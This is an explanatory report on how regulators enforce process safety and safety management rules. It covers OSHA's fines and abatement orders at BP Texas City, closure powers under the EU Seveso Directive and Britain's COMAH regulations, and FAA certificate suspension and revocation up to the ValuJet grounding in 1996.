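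The fine was large because OSHA issued many separate citations. It issued 167 for electrical equipment that was unsafe around flammable vapour, which would total $11.69 million at the maximum of $70,000 each. OSHA also cited BP for failing to compile written process safety information and to evaluate what an explosion would do to the trailers. These failings are better evidence of how the refinery was managed, but pieces of equipment are easier to count as separate violations.

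BP had to hire an outside firm to audit process safety management across the whole refinery, and to carry out all the firm's feasible recommendations. It also had to work out how the unit that exploded could operate safely and notify OSHA if it decided to restart the unit, but it did not need OSHA's permission. The deadline for correcting everything was 22 September 2009.

Four more workers died at the refinery between 2006 and 2008, according to an OSHA fact sheet on the case. One was crushed, one was electrocuted, and one died in a collision with a front-end loader. The fourth, a BP employee, died in a process accident in January 2008, when the top of a pressure vessel blew off. OSHA responded with four serious citations under the process safety standard. In another case from the monitoring period, it proposed $92,000 in fines for five violations, one of them willful, according to Reliable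 Plant's *OSHA fines BP $92K for violations at Texas City refinery*.

In May 2009 OSHA began a six-month inspection to see whether BP had done what it promised in a 2005 agreement. On 30 October the US Department of Labor announced that OSHA was proposing $87,430,000 in new penalties. Of these, $56.7 million was for 270 failures to abate, each at $7,000 a day for 30 days. The other $30.73 million was for 439 new willful violations at $70,000 each, many of them involving pressure relief systems. All 270 failures to abate fell under two provisions of the agreement. If OSHA had counted one failure per provision, the maximum penalty for them would have been $420,000.

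BP contested all the citations. Claims Journal (2009) reported that the refinery's manager called its efforts "among the most strenuous and comprehensive that the refining industry has ever seen". Within weeks, government lawyers found that OSHA had counted 29 of the failures twice. Removing the duplicates left 241 failures and cut the penalty for them by $6.09 million, to about $50.6 million.

In August 2010 BP agreed to pay that sum in full. The US Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010) describes the other terms. BP would set aside at least $500 million for safety at the refinery, review its equipment on a fixed schedule, hire independent experts to monitor the work and report to OSHA every quarter. It would also set up a liaison between its boards of directors and OSHA so that the agency could raise problems with the directors.

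It took until July 2012 to settle 409 of the 439 willful citations, and the other 30 stayed in dispute. BP paid $13,027,000. The US Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* gives the outcome for each group of citations.

| Original willful citations | Outcome in 2012 |
|---|---|
| 57 | BP accepted them as willful |
| 31 | BP accepted them as serious |
| 61 | Became 34 repeat citations |
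| 150 | Became 92 unclassified citations |
| 110 | OSHA withdrew them |
| 30 | Became 22 citations that BP continued to contest |

Only 13% of the citations kept the willful label. Some of that reflects bargaining, but OSHA withdrew 110 citations, a quarter of the total, because BP produced documents showing that some of the equipment was outside the standard, out of service or in line with good engineering practice. OSHA and independent experts checked the documents. The withdrawals are a reason for allowing employers to contest findings before they pay. They also suggest that BP's records were hard to use, since the company produced this evidence only after the citations.

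In July 2012, OSHA established through inspections that BP had corrected all the failures to abate, more than seven years after the explosion and nearly three years after the original deadline. By then BP had agreed to pay about $85 million in penalties across the three settlements, roughly a sixth of what it had committed in 2010 to spend on safety at the refinery. The case supports the view that an order to correct can matter more than the fine, but it also shows how slowly such an order can work when the regulator cannot halt the plant in the meantime.

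### Fines for recent accidents

Most fines after fatal explosions are much smaller. In August 2025 an explosion at US Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania killed two employees and injured 12 people. OSHA concluded that the company had not followed the rules on managing safety and isolating energy sources during dangerous work around flammable gas. It cited US Steel for seven serious violations and one other-than-serious violation, and proposed $118,214 in fines, according to the US Department of Labor (2026). The release lists process safety management as a related topic but does not identify the standards that the company broke. The most OSHA could have proposed for eight violations with those classifications was $132,400.

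OSHA had proposed a similar amount, $99,000, twelve years earlier, after a 2013 explosion at the Williams Olefins plant in Louisiana killed two workers and injured 80. The proposed fine was for six process safety violations, one of them willful (Insurance Journal, 2013). Both proposals were far below the BP totals because OSHA cited only six violations here and eight in the other case.

A chemical spill near Houston in December 2025 shows how counting violations separately can raise a penalty. The terminal operator BWC Terminals mixed two kinds of sulphuric acid despite safety warnings, and the resulting pressure ruptured a line and released a million gallons. OSHA proposed $82,750 against BWC for six serious violations. The US Department of Labor announced in June 2026 that OSHA had proposed $3,045,452 against One Way Environmental Services, a subcontractor that sent labourers to clean up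 the spill without adequate training or respirator fit tests. The subcontractor's 18 egregious willful violations explain nearly all of the difference. OSHA can count each untrained worker as a separate violation, which is much harder to do with a bad decision about mixing acid.

### The Severe Violator Enforcement Program

OSHA may cite a company, receive proof that it has corrected the fault and never return to the site. For employers that have shown indifference to their duties, OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2022) requires a follow-up inspection. The agency may also raise the case with the company's senior management and refuse to reduce its penalties.

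An employer enters the programme if it has at least two willful or repeated violations, or receives failure-to-abate notices, based on high-gravity serious violations. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, puts the follow-up inspection one to two years after the citation becomes final, while a legal summary on Mondaq puts it within one year. OSHA inspects even if the employer has already sent proof of correction. It can remove an employer from the programme after three years.

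The entry rules depend on the employer's conduct, so a deadly accident is not enough. US Steel's eight violations at Clairton would not qualify because OSHA classified none of them as willful or repeated. If a company does qualify, the follow-up inspection can lead to repeat citations or daily penalties for failure to abate. If the company still keeps a dangerous process running, no one can force it to stop until OSHA persuades a court that the danger is imminent.

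## Prohibition of operation under the Seveso Directive

In the European Union, the authority that inspects a chemical plant can usually stop it operating without first going to court. This power comes from Article 19 of Directive 2012/18/EU. Yet member states reported stopping only 67 establishments in the four years to 2022. Some inspectors doubt that a court would let them close a plant for bad management alone.

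### What Article 19 requires

Article 19 requires member states to prohibit the use or bringing into use of any establishment, installation or storage facility if the operator's measures for preventing and mitigating major accidents are seriously deficient. The duty extends to "any part thereof", so an authority can close one tank and leave the rest of a site running. It can also keep a new unit from starting.

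The test concerns the operator's measures rather than the plant's condition on a given day. OSHA has to persuade a court that a danger is imminent, whereas a Seveso authority has to show that the operator's measures are seriously deficient. Those measures include the operator's accident-prevention policy and, at upper-tier sites, its SMS, so a bad enough SMS can in principle meet the test. The directive does not define "seriously deficient", however, so national authorities have to decide what qualifies.

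The next sentence requires them to take into account, when judging the operator's measures, serious failures to carry out the actions that an inspection report called for. An ignored finding does not automatically lead to closure, and other evidence counts too. But ignoring a finding shows that the operator knew about a fault and did not fix it. It is also easy to prove, since the authority needs only its own letter, the deadline and the result of a second visit.

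Article 19 also allows member states to prohibit operation if the operator has not submitted a notification, report or other required information on time. The authority then only has to establish that the document was not submitted on time, without judging the operator's measures. This option applies less clearly to a safety report that is on time but poor, so an authority that wanted to close the plant over such a report would probably have to argue that the measures themselves were seriously deficient.

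Member States must let operators appeal against a prohibition order to a body determined by national law. Article 19 does not specify whether the plant stays closed during the appeal, or what ends the order.

Suppose a Seveso authority inspected the hotter reactor and found that nobody had reviewed the change. One skipped review would hardly make the operator's measures seriously deficient. The authority would tell the operator to do the review and check the relief valve. If the operator did neither and kept running the reactor hot, the authority would have a much stronger case for closing it, even without knowing whether the valve was too small.

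### The British version

Regulation 23 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* applies the same rule in Britain. The competent authority (HSE, or ONR at nuclear sites, acting with the environmental regulator) must prohibit operation where measures are seriously deficient, and may do so where the operator has missed a deadline for submitting information. The regulation does not define "seriously deficient" either.

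COMAH adds a procedure in which the authority serves the operator a notice stating the reasons and the date it takes effect. Delaying that date could give the operator time to shut a process down safely. The operator must comply, and the Environment Agency lists a breach of a COMAH requirement as an offence under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

The operator can appeal to an employment tribunal on the same terms as a firm that receives an ordinary HSE prohibition notice. Under section 24 of the 1974 Act, an appeal suspends the notice only if the tribunal orders it. In the United States, contesting an OSHA citation in good faith suspends it automatically.

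In Britain, the authority can also prohibit operation after reviewing a safety report. Under regulation 22, once an upper-tier operator submits its report, the authority must either tell the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time or, if necessary, prohibit operation under regulation 23. This route is most useful before a new plant starts, when there is no operating record to inspect and stopping costs less than it would later.

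*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* (1999), which the current 2015 rules replaced, contained the same duty and option. The 1999 rules also expressly allowed the authority to list in the notice the measures that would lead to its withdrawal. The 2015 rules dropped that provision, though an operator can often work out what to fix from the reasons given. They also added a requirement to consider ignored inspection findings.

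### How often authorities prohibit operation

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), nine of the 27 member states reported prohibiting operation because of seriously deficient measures between 2019 and 2022. The orders concerned 67 establishments, or 0.6% of the 11,059 that the directive covered in 2022. That is about 17 establishments a year.

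Prohibitions are also rare compared with inspections. Member states reported inspecting 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year and 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years. That implies at least about 19,600 inspections over the four years, or at most about one prohibition per 290 inspections. The Commission did not break down the 67 prohibitions by type of failing, so its total does not show whether any were based on management failings alone.

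Eighteen member states reported no prohibitions, and chance could explain some of these. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland have about two-thirds of the sites, and the other 22 countries average about 170 each. If every site in the Union had the same 0.6% chance of closure, a country with 170 sites would have about a 36% chance of reporting none. Roughly eight of the 22 would then report none, or somewhat more because their numbers of sites vary, which is still well below eighteen. The more likely explanation seems to be that national authorities differ in how readily they use the power, though the dangerous plants may instead be concentrated in a few countries.

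The European Commission had published a similar report in 2021, covering 2015 to 2018. Most member states reported no prohibitions in that period either. Member states recorded 8,207 coercive measures in total, of which the Netherlands and Romania accounted for 7,609 and the other 26 countries, which then included Britain, for 598. Differences in what each country counts probably explain much of that gap.

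The Commission explained the low numbers by saying that authorities prefer corrective steps such as warnings, and that cooperation with operators generally works well. The numbers would also be low if authorities were reluctant to close plants that ought to stop operating, and the Commission's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The 2021 survey of Seveso authorities

Hungary's disaster-management directorate wanted to know whether any country had a checklist for deciding when measures are seriously deficient, so that prohibitions would be more likely to survive an appeal. *Survey on Enforcement* (Domján, 2021) presents answers from 20 respondents in 19 countries, including Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the Seveso rules.

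Inspectors can start the process in most of these countries. Ten respondents reported that the Seveso inspectorate has this power, five that both the inspectorate and another Seveso authority have it, and two that only another Seveso authority does. Half of the respondents reported that the authority prohibits operation by its own decision. Another five reported that it can do so by decision or by suspending or revoking the operating permit, and one that it acts only through the permit. Two reported that a decision is combined with a prosecution in court.

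The survey also asked how many prohibitions there had been, but the totals are hard to use. Domján counted 38 under Seveso III in the previous five years, 35 plus "many" over the previous decade, and 13 plus "many" after an accident. The "many" came from Germany, which has about a third of the Union's Seveso sites, so the totals may leave out the largest number. Without Germany's answer, the ten-year figure is smaller than the five-year one, which suggests that respondents did not answer both questions on the same basis. Domján put the "efficiency" of prohibition at 92% without defining it. The figure matches 35 divided by 38, but it does not show that 92% of the orders made a plant safer.

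Respondents also counted different things. Lithuania's cases concerned particular pieces of hazardous equipment, not whole sites. In Italy, the national body does not always hear about local decisions. The Dutch authority announces a prohibition before imposing it. The companies concerned then stopped the relevant parts of their plants themselves, so the Dutch respondent reported no successful prohibitions. Finnish companies often decide on their own not to restart after an accident. Several plants may therefore have stopped operating in a country with few formal orders.

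Accidents prompt many of the orders. The 13 cases exclude Germany, whose respondent described prohibition as mostly a response to an incident and often limited to a critical installation or a single process. An explosion gives an authority physical evidence that something was wrong, but an authority that wants to close a unit because of a poor safety management system usually has less evidence.

### Written criteria

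Fifteen respondents had no specific criteria for "seriously deficient" and decided case by case. Romania had criteria in legislation, and Norway had them in guidance for its officials. Finland and Slovakia described rules that depend largely on whether the operator responds. In Finland, the authority sets a deadline, then imposes fines, and then prohibits operation. Slovakia's criteria are an imminent threat to people, the environment or property, or an operator's failure to remedy serious violations or deficiencies.

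Romania has the most detailed criteria, which it adopted by ministerial order in July 2021, less than three months before Domján presented the survey. *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania* sorts them into three groups.

- Organisational: the operator has not submitted a required document on time, has not analysed its risks by the prescribed methods, or has no emergency response service. The group also covers missing SMS information, and SMS information that does not suit the complexity of the site.
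- Technical: the site lacks the required fire protection, safety systems, measuring equipment or means of warning the public, or the operator has not carried out technical measures that its own safety report identified.
- Location: the site is too close to homes or public places, for example because the operator changed a process without updating its documents and informing the authorities.

The Romanian authorities must also not harm the operator's business without justification. If safety equipment is not working as designed, the operator can avoid a prohibition by showing that the fault is temporary and that adequate substitutes are in place.

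Romania's organisational criteria mostly concern what the operator has written down. They would cover a plant whose safety report left out its procedure for managing change, but not obviously one that submitted an excellent procedure and then ignored it, unless another criterion applied. The closest match for the hotter reactor is the location criterion on changes, which applies only if the change leaves too little distance between the plant and its neighbours.

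Norway's Seveso authorities share an unpublished procedure under which they are to consider prohibition in response to serious deviations in an operator's systems, extensive organisational or technical changes that affect safety, serious incidents and serious messages of concern. They are also to consider it when an operator has not corrected organisational or technical deficiencies by the deadline. These grounds cover more kinds of bad management than the Romanian list but leave more to judgement, and operators cannot look up the threshold in advance.

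A respondent from Belgium, for whom criteria would matter less, described prohibition there as a last resort in a longer strategy. The Belgian authority had considered it only for companies where frequent inspections and formal statements from top managers had not worked. The respondent could not imagine prohibiting operation over one specific deficiency, because very poor performers typically have many technical and managerial ones.

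### What happened on appeal

Domján collected examples of decisions that operators had challenged. The examples are not a representative sample, and some concern permits or equipment rather than a ban on a whole site. The Croatian entry combines two descriptions that appear to refer to the same case.

| Country | What the authority did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Revoked a high-hazard site's permit after an accident and an inspection | The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision |
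| Hungary | Stopped leaking equipment at a fertiliser plant until the fault was fixed | The court upheld the decision |
| Croatia | Stopped a petrochemical operator that was working without an approved safety report | The environment ministry rejected the appeal |
| Bulgaria | Changed the conditions of a high-hazard site's permit | The Supreme Administrative Court annulled most of the changes |
| Hungary | Moved to close an entire ageing plant by revoking its permit | The court annulled the decision |
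| Italy | Issued a decision against a company in financial crisis | A regional court suspended the decision in 2019 |

In the successful Hungarian case, inspectors had smelled hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, and found dead birds around a leaking process tank. They shut the process down safely and prohibited the use of that equipment only. When the Hungarian authority tried to close a whole plant, it argued that the equipment had aged badly and that the site lacked the staff and material conditions for safe operation. The court found that the authority had not proved this well enough.

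The Bulgarian authority lost because it had not given adequate reasons for the new permit conditions, and the court could not tell what criteria the authority had used. The court kept some conditions, such as one that reduced the amount of explosives in the warehouses. In Italy, the operator showed that it had already begun to do what the authority had asked.

In the three cases that authorities lost, they failed on proof, reasons or timing. None of the courts ruled that management failings cannot justify closure. The Hungarian authority had alleged physical deterioration, so a technical ground did not guarantee success either.

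### The argument that a paper failing cannot justify closure

The Belgian respondent thought it would be very difficult to prohibit operation by an operator that had only procedural deficiencies, not technical ones. There has to be "a real, tangible safety problem, not just a paper problem", the respondent said. The German respondent would not rely on "soft skill deficiencies" such as a lack of competence, because they are hard to demonstrate in court. German authorities mostly rely on technical deficiencies, and they commission reports from outside experts. The Italian respondent said that judges and lawyers do not easily handle questions about how a firm has implemented its safety management system. The Dutch respondent said that courts find it very difficult to determine when a major accident could happen and which measures are necessary.

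The argument is roughly that a prohibition must survive an appeal, so the authority has to prove that the operator's measures are seriously deficient. An expert can measure a corroded tank and explain to a judge when it would fail, but cannot say with similar confidence that a poor training programme will cause an accident. A court will therefore tend to side with the operator, which is losing money every day, so the authority should not issue the order.

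Article 19 does not support the argument that prohibition for procedural failings alone is difficult. It does not limit "measures" to equipment, and it gives weight to ignored inspection findings whether they concern a valve or a procedure. It also lets an authority close a plant over a missing document without proving that the plant is dangerous. Any difficulty would lie in proof and in what judges will accept.

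The survey contains little evidence on either point. The Croatian case seems to contradict the argument, since the inspectors acted because the operator lacked an approved safety report, and the ministry supported them. However, a ministry may be more sympathetic to an inspector's decision than an independent court would be. The Italian comment concerned criminal cases, where a prosecutor generally has to meet a higher standard of proof than an authority defending a prohibition order. Most importantly, authorities do not bring such cases when they expect to lose, so courts have had few chances to test that expectation.

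The argument is also more convincing for some procedural failings than for others. A court can easily confirm that a safety report does not exist, and it can check from letters and records that an operator ignored three instructions to train its night shift. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a complete and faithfully followed risk assessment, like the one at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant, was so badly reasoned that the plant had to stop operating.

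Romania has tried to remove part of the difficulty through legislation. Its law lists missing SMS information as a ground for prohibition, so an authority can argue that the court need only check whether the information is missing, not predict an accident. The operator could still object that closing a plant over a gap in its documents harms its business without justification, and in October 2021 the rule was too new to have a record in the courts. Closure may also be unwise even when the law allows it, since a missing document is only weak evidence that the operator is dangerous.

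Some of the criteria that respondents themselves suggested also went beyond equipment. They included too few trained staff, systematic failure to follow process-control procedures, repeated major violations and failure to correct them. These are management failings, but each can leave records that an authority could put before a judge.

A narrower version of the Belgian argument is therefore plausible. An authority would struggle to defend closing a plant because inspectors judge its management to be poor, when nobody has found a missing document, an ignored instruction or a physical fault. It can often avoid this by first ordering the operator to correct the failing by a set date, then returning to check and closing the plant if the operator has done nothing. The court then has to decide whether the operator obeyed, which is easier than deciding whether its procedures were good. The Norwegian,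 Finnish and Slovak rules all allow this kind of escalation, and Article 19 encourages it.

Escalation takes time, though, and the plant usually runs in the meantime. An operator can also do just enough to show progress, as the Italian company apparently did in 2019. If a severe accident could happen at any time, inspectors do better to look immediately for a physical consequence of the management failing, such as an undersized relief valve at the hotter reactor. This works only where there is something to measure, so a plant with chaotic management but equipment that is still sound would probably stay open.

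### How an authority lifts an order

Article 19 leaves it to national law how an order is lifted. In Britain, the authority withdraws its notice in writing. In Romania, the operator may carry out repairs while the prohibition is in force. It then sends the authorities a letter with evidence that it has corrected the deficiencies. The authorities examine the request, visiting the site if necessary, and propose ending or continuing the prohibition. The operator can go to court at any point in this process.

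These orders are remedial. In a Belgian case, the authority temporarily suspended a company's permit and required repairs and modifications. Seveso inspectors verified the work before the company got its permit back. The company decided never to restart some parts of the plant. The German respondent reported that authorities can prohibit an installation from operating after an incident until the operator has taken technical measures against another accident, and that this works almost perfectly, usually without going to court.

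Restart conditions are simpler for equipment than for management. An inspector can confirm in one visit that a new valve is the right size. If the plant was shut because a document was missing, the operator can write and submit one, perhaps within days, but this does not show that staff will follow it. The authority can interview employees and watch drills during the shutdown, but it cannot observe how they handle a process change under production pressure until the plant is running again. Since Article 19 applies to parts of a site, an authority could let one unit restart first, inspect how staff manage it, and keep the others closed until it is satisfied.

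The survey does not show that any authority has done this for a management failing. Two of Norway's three prohibitions ended when the operators made changes that satisfied the authorities. The third operator fought the order for a long time and then closed its site.

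## Suspending or revoking a certificate: the FAA

An airline may carry paying passengers only while it holds a certificate from the FAA, which the agency can suspend or revoke by its own order. OSHA does not license chemical plants, so it must persuade a judge to stop work at one. An airline that appeals an FAA order can normally keep flying until the appeal ends, unless the FAA declares an emergency.

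### Who has to prove what

Under 49 U.S.C. 44705, the FAA issues an airline's certificate only if it finds, after investigating, that the company is properly equipped and able to operate safely. According to the FAA's *Part 5 FAQ* (2025), a company that has applied for a charter certificate since 28 May 2024 must have a safety management system (SMS), and inspectors check it during certification. If the company's method for assessing risk is poor, the FAA can withhold the certificate until the company improves the method.

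Once the company holds a certificate, the burden of proof moves to the FAA, which must show on appeal that its case is more likely right than wrong. A new charter company with a doubtful SMS therefore cannot fly until it shows that the SMS is adequate, while an established company with the same SMS can keep flying until the FAA shows that it is inadequate.

The established company still has to supply much of the evidence. The FAA may reinspect it at any time. An airline must also give the FAA, on request, all the information needed to show that its SMS meets Part 5, according to the FAA's guidance for inspectors, *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2025). An airline that cannot do so has broken the rule, and the FAA can prove that with little more than its request and the airline's reply.

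Section 44709 of the same title lets the FAA act against a certificate if it decides, after an inspection or other investigation, that air safety and the public interest require it. The test does not require a violation, so the FAA could in principle act against a company that had broken no specific rule. Proof of a violation is also not enough by itself to justify grounding an airline, because the company can argue that safety does not require it.

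Inspectors can act faster against equipment. If an inspector decides that an airline's aircraft or engine is unfit for safe operation and notifies the airline, the airline may not use it in air transport for five days unless the FAA clears it sooner. Inspectors have no similar power to ground an airline over its risk assessments.

### Amendment, suspension and revocation

The FAA's enforcement manual, Order 2150.3C (FAA, 2022), explains to staff how to use these powers. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026) reports that the order was still in force in 2026, when the agency added a programme on dangerous drone flights.

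| Action | Main purpose | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Removes or restricts part of what the company may do | A further change by the FAA |
| Suspension for a fixed number of days | Punishment and deterrence | The last day |
| Indefinite suspension | Remedy | The company shows that it meets the standard |
| Revocation | Remedy for lack of qualification | Nothing; the company has to apply for a new certificate |

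An airline's certificate comes with operations specifications, which list the aircraft, areas and kinds of flying the FAA has authorised. By amending them, the FAA could stop an airline from flying to a difficult airport while leaving its other routes alone. FAA rules give the airline at least seven days to comment on a proposed change. Except in an emergency, the change takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the airline receives the decision. The FAA's 2024 cap on Boeing's 737 MAX output, covered in the next section, similarly limited a manufacturer without stopping its production.

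To set the length of a fixed suspension, officials grade the severity of the violation and the company's culpability, use the two grades to find a range of days, and then adjust for aggravating and mitigating factors. They also consider how well the company can absorb the sanction. The length does not depend on whether the company's management is sound today.

The FAA generally has six months from a violation to begin a punitive certificate action, and two years to seek most fines. Six months is short for a management failing, because an inspector may discover a missing risk assessment a year after the flights began. By then the FAA could usually still propose a fine, but it would probably be too late to suspend the certificate as punishment for those first flights. The six-month limit does not apply when the FAA alleges that a company lacks the qualifications to hold a certificate.

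The FAA revokes the certificates of companies that lack those qualifications. Congress requires revocation in some cases, including when the certificate holder has been convicted of a federal crime involving counterfeit aircraft parts. In other cases, the FAA has to judge whether the company's conduct shows that it is unfit. *Enforcement Actions*, a guide from the pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, explains that the order lists conduct that usually leads to revocation because it shows a lack of care, judgement or responsibility.

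A revocation can count against a company's managers at their next employer. Under the certification rules, the FAA may refuse a new certificate to a company that has lost one. It may also refuse an applicant that gives a key post to someone who held a similar post at a company that lost its certificate and who materially contributed to the loss. A company may therefore be unable to get around a revocation by dissolving and starting again with the same director of operations.

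The order allows both remedial and punitive sanctions for the same conduct. The FAA could suspend a company's certificate until it fixed its training programme and also fine it for having flown with untrained pilots.

### Emergency orders and appeals

The FAA must tell a certificate holder the charges or other reasons before it acts against the certificate. Except in an emergency, it must also give the holder a chance to answer. If the FAA then issues the order, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA. The Board's judges hear the evidence anew and do not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. Either side can appeal a judge's decision to the full Board, and a federal court of appeals can review the Board's decision.

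In an ordinary case, the holder has 20 days to appeal, and the appeal suspends the FAA's order. An airline can go on flying while its lawyers dispute a 30-day suspension, as an American chemical plant can delay a correction by contesting a citation. If the FAA tells the Board that there is an emergency and that safety requires the order to take effect immediately, an appeal no longer suspends it. Shorter deadlines then apply:

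- The holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency.
- The Board must answer that request within five days. If it finds no emergency, it suspends the order while the appeal continues.
- The holder has 10 days to appeal against the order itself.
- The Board must decide the appeal within 60 days of the FAA's notice of the emergency.

The FAA's power to ground an airline immediately is severe even though the appeal is fast, because an airline without revenue for 60 days may run out of money before it wins. The airline can ask to resume flying within a week, but at that stage the Board considers whether the order should apply immediately, not whether the FAA is right on every point.

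The FAA has stronger powers over commercial rocket launches than over airlines. When it suspends a launch licence, the suspension normally takes effect at once and lasts through any review, and the FAA does not have to declare an emergency. A launch company can often wait for a decision, though the delay may be expensive, while an airline has passengers booked for the next morning.

Suppose an established charter company with an SMS starts night flights to a mountain airstrip without assessing the risk. If the pilots are qualified and the flights have gone well, an emergency order would be hard to defend, because the FAA would have to explain why the missing assessment put passengers in immediate danger. If an inspector also found that the aircraft could not climb over the ridge after an engine failure, the danger would be much easier to show. The FAA could then stop those flights without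 restricting the company's other routes.

### How a Part 5 failing becomes an enforcement case

When the FAA first required airlines to have an SMS, three industry commenters worried about how it would enforce the rule. One of them, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, wanted the agency to publish an enforcement plan and invite comments on it. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) contains no such plan. The agency replied that every SMS would be different, that compliance would depend on the facts of each case, and that it would use its discretion in deciding when to enforce.

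This answer gives an airline little idea of what would make it lose its certificate. But a fixed list would have been hard to write because the 90 airlines covered by the rule varied so much in size. A third had ten or fewer aircraft, and a tenth had more than 270. A safety director who records hazards in a spreadsheet might be enough for a small airline but plainly inadequate for a large one.

The 2015 rule gave airlines six months from 9 March 2015 to submit a plan and three years to put the whole SMS in place. The FAA had to approve each plan within the first year. The 2024 rule required airlines to revise their SMSs by 28 May 2025, for example by adding a code of ethics and a process for sharing information about hazards with other companies. The FAA does not have to accept these revisions before they take effect.

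Existing charter and air-tour companies must send the FAA a declaration of compliance by their May 2027 deadline. The accountable executive or another senior manager signs it, and the company doesn't have to attach its SMS manual. The FAA tells inspectors that acknowledging the declaration does not mean approving the SMS. Inspectors check the SMS later, during routine surveillance, and may first contact the company about it by asking for a copy of its procedures.

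An existing charter company can therefore operate for some time with an SMS that no official has read. The FAA can still use the declaration later, because it is a legal document signed by a senior manager. If the manager knew that there was no working SMS, the case would be about a deliberate false statement to the regulator rather than a poor procedure.

A risk assessment can also create duties. Airlines must keep a manual of procedures for their staff and, according to the 2015 rule, must follow it. Suppose an airline's SMS identifies a hazard on a mountain approach, and the airline adds a minimum cloud height to its manual. If its pilots then ignore that minimum, the FAA can charge the airline with violating its manual without arguing about whether the SMS was adequate. The airline would have been harder to charge if it had never noticed the hazard. The FAA can't turn one airline's solution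 into a rule for all airlines without formal rulemaking.

An airline cannot use its safety management system (SMS) to justify breaking other rules. If a regulation requires an inspection every 500 hours, the airline may not decide through its own risk assessment that 700 is acceptable.

### The Compliance Program

Most failings do not lead to certificate action. Under its Compliance Program (called the Compliance Philosophy until 2018), the FAA prefers correction to punishment for companies that are willing and able to comply. John Duncan, then a senior FAA safety official, described the job in 2018 as "To fix the problem, not to punish", according to the National Law Review's *Federal Aviation Administration Order 2150.3C*.

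Under the order, a company can show that it is willing by accepting responsibility, sharing information openly, and promptly making or agreeing to the necessary corrections. It can show that it is able by having enough money, staff and time, access to the necessary data and equipment, and the required technical knowledge, including knowledge it can gain by making the correction. A small charter company where nobody knows how to assess a new route could therefore qualify if it agreed to train somebody.

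If the company qualifies, the FAA may respond with a compliance action. The inspector records what went wrong and why, how the company corrected it, and whether that restored compliance. The FAA does not treat a compliance action as a finding of violation, but its staff consider it when deciding how to respond to a later failing.

When inspectors believe a compliance action would not be enough, they can take administrative action. In a warning notice, they describe the failing and ask the company to comply in future. In a letter of correction, they also record what the company has agreed to do and by when, and they return to check whether the work is finished.

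Staff must refer a case to the FAA's lawyers for legal enforcement in any of these circumstances:

- The company acted deliberately, knowing that its conduct was prohibited.
- It was reckless, showing gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it.
- It failed to complete a correction on terms that satisfied the FAA.
- Its conduct created or threatened an unacceptable risk, and the director of the responsible FAA office has decided that milder measures would not be enough.
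- A statute or regulation requires legal action.

The lawyers may then propose a fine rather than action against the certificate. In unusual cases, unless the law requires enforcement, senior officials can agree to administrative action instead, but they must explain in writing why legal action would serve no useful purpose.

Inspectors use their judgement on repeated failings. The order defines these to include violations of different rules that share a root cause, which fits a systemic management failing well. If the charter company skipped its risk assessment, let its training lapse and lost its maintenance records because one overworked manager did all three jobs, an inspector could treat the violations as repeated and still choose a compliance action.

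The FAA refers a company for legal enforcement if it does not carry out an agreed correction, but a company that carries one out without success may only have to try again. If the charter company never assessed the mountain route, it would face enforcement for the original failing and for any later ones that the assessment should have prevented. If it assessed the route carefully but missed the ridge, it might only have to revise the assessment. This is fair to an honest operator, but an ineffective procedure, which may be the most dangerous kind of deficiency, can go through several rounds of correction while the flights continue.

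Those rounds also use up the time the FAA has to punish the company. A new training programme might take nine months, but the FAA has only six months to begin a punitive certificate action. The order tells staff to watch the deadlines and, where appropriate, to consult the lawyers about an agreement in which the company waives or extends them. If there is no agreement and the company fails to finish the programme in the ninth month, the FAA could still fine it for the original violation, and the failure would be new evidence about whether the company is fit to hold a certificate.

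The FAA also gives companies and their employees reasons to report violations. Under its voluntary disclosure programme, it generally takes no enforcement action over a violation that a company promptly discloses and corrects. A separate safety programme protects reports from employees, except in cases such as suspected crimes, substance abuse or intentional falsification. An employee who took part in a violation because managers encouraged or condoned it can ask for leniency in return for evidence about the company, but only the FAA's chief counsel can grant leniency.

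An inspector who sees a weak safety culture but no broken rule can recommend better practices. The company may refuse, and the FAA cannot take enforcement action over the refusal.

### ValuJet, 1996

ValuJet was a low-cost airline based in Atlanta that began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had about 50 by early 1996. It relied heavily on outside contractors for maintenance. After a series of incidents, the FAA began a special programme of inspections in February 1996 and warned the airline that month that it seemed to lack the structure to handle its rapid growth, and that its organisational culture might conflict with safety. An internal FAA report recommended that the agency consider making the airline requalify for its certificate, but ValuJet continued to fly.

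On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire started in the cargo hold, which contained oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had removed from other aircraft. These devices produce oxygen through a chemical reaction that also gives off great heat. Many of them had never been discharged, but the shipping paperwork described them as empty, and SabreTech had not packed them properly. In its 1997 accident report, the NTSB blamed SabreTech, ValuJet's failure to oversee its contractors, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

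The government first defended the airline, and the Transportation Secretary, Federico Peña, assured the public that it was safe. The FAA then carried out roughly 2,000 inspections in about a month, while ValuJet cut its schedule by about half. The inspectors reported serious deficiencies: ValuJet could not show that some of its aircraft were airworthy, its maintenance programme had systemic faults, it lacked engineering capability, and it did not control the quality of its contractors' work.

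On 17 June the FAA announced that ValuJet had agreed to stop flying under a consent order, a settlement with the force of an FAA order. ValuJet did not have to admit wrongdoing in court, and the FAA did not have to prove its findings to the NTSB. ValuJet also agreed to pay $2 million towards the cost of the inspections.

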